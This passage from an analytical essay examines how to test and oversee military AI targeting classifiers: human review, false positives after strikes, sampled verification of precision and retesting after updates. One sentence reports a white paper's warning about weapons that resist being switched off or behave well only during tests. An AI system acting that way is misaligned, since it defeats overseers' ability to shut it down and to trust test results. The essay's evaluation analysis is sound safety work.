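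The point about blame has some support among officers. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", Military Times reported. That rule is reasonable as long as the commander had the time and information to catch the error, but a commander with 43 seconds and a blurred image probably didn't.

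Vasankari wants people to support the system instead of checking every decision it makes. He proposes that armed forces admit that human judgement is limited, accept a system if it measurably improves on human performance, and judge it by its results. The person working with the system would then mainly ask whether she knows something that it doesn't.

This fits the figures for degraded images, since a reviewer with outside information can reject errors that are invisible on the screen. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, one of Vasankari's examples, did this in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles. He dismissed the alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

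The proposal is weaker when the reviewer has no information beyond what the system gives her. Under jamming, nine-tenths of the noisy sensor's flags are wrong, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about a particular lorry should still refuse to approve an attack on it. She can do that only if her role includes stopping the system as well as helping it. The proposal also assumes that the software outperforms people, but human analysts performed much better than the software in the published Maven figures. Vasankari acknowledges that researchers still have to compare his arrangement with conventional oversight.

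Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that armed forces should shift their attention from the model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" with the people who use it. Both writers are right that the test should cover people and software together. But testers still need the software's own error rate to predict how well the team will perform, because the same reviewer reaches 97.5% precision with the clean sensor and 35% with the noisy one.

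The paradox depends on how reliable people believe the system is, so telling them its measured reliability may be part of the remedy. A reviewer who knows that one flag in nine is wrong today, and that nine in ten were wrong during yesterday's jamming, has more reason to look carefully than one who has been told only that the system is highly reliable.

### Finding out about false positives after a strike

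A unit can keep its error-rate figures up to date only if it learns which of its flags were wrong, and a strike often destroys the evidence. The vehicle may have burned, the road may be in enemy territory, and a drone overhead can confirm a hit without showing what the driver was carrying. Survivors are the people most likely to know, but the attacker may have no contact with them or may not believe them. After the strike on the van at Barisha, journalists had to sue to obtain the military's own report.

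Suppose an army attacks all 918 objects that the clean sensor flags, including 99 civilian ones, and later learns of only one in ten of these errors. Its records will show about ten mistakes and a precision of 98.9%, when the true figure is 89%. If engineers then train the classifier on these records, about 89 civilian objects will be labeled "military". These objects were already the hardest for the classifier to identify, so the next version may be more likely to repeat the mistakes.

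Investigators can reduce this bias, but they need staff. Military Times, citing Politico, reported in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. If confirmed civilian deaths fell after such a cut, that would be weak evidence that targeting had improved.

Even recordings that exist may go unused. Vasankari spent ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025 with drone companies and soldiers. The pilots' stations could record video, but he heard that nobody was making coordinated use of the recordings. He cautions that he saw only a small part of what was going on.

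Checking a random sample of flags before any attack would give better information. If independent sources confirm all 59 flags in a sample, the unit can be 95% confident that precision is above 95%. For the same confidence that precision is above 99%, it needs 299 flags, all confirmed. The drone still has to examine around 7,000 vehicles to produce 59 flags, but the testers have to verify only those 59. The result applies to the district and conditions sampled, and it will overstate precision once the base rate falls. The sample also doesn't measure missed targets, so the unit should check some unflagged vehicles too.

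### Retesting after every change

A test result applies only to the software version and sensor that were tested. Vasankari notes that new data and updated models invalidate earlier assurance, or at least call for a new evaluation. A new lens or a higher flight path can have the same effect, even if the software has not changed.

In their white paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn that a classifier loses accuracy as a conflict changes the environment in which it works. They give new uniforms as an example and add that a change in legal definitions can make old training labels wrong. These warnings are consistent with the experiments on distance, weather and background. They also warn of weapons that resist being switched off or behave well only during tests, but they support this with invented scenarios, and those risks have little to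 do with a fixed image classifier.

By RAND's estimate, a finished update can reach users within hours, but collecting a new test set of 3,000 independent civilian vehicles could take months. Engineers can and should rerun old recordings overnight to check whether the update has created new errors on familiar objects. But once they have seen which recordings caused errors, they will tend to fix those cases in particular, and the old test will make the new version look better than it is. Testers therefore have to keep some recordings that the engineers never see.

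Until those testers have finished, the unit has to choose between a new version with no measured error rate and an old one with a known weakness. If the weakness appears only in rain, the unit can keep using the old version in dry weather. If an opponent has learned to exploit the weakness at will, the old version's measured error rate no longer applies, and the unit should withdraw the classifier from target selection until the tests are complete.
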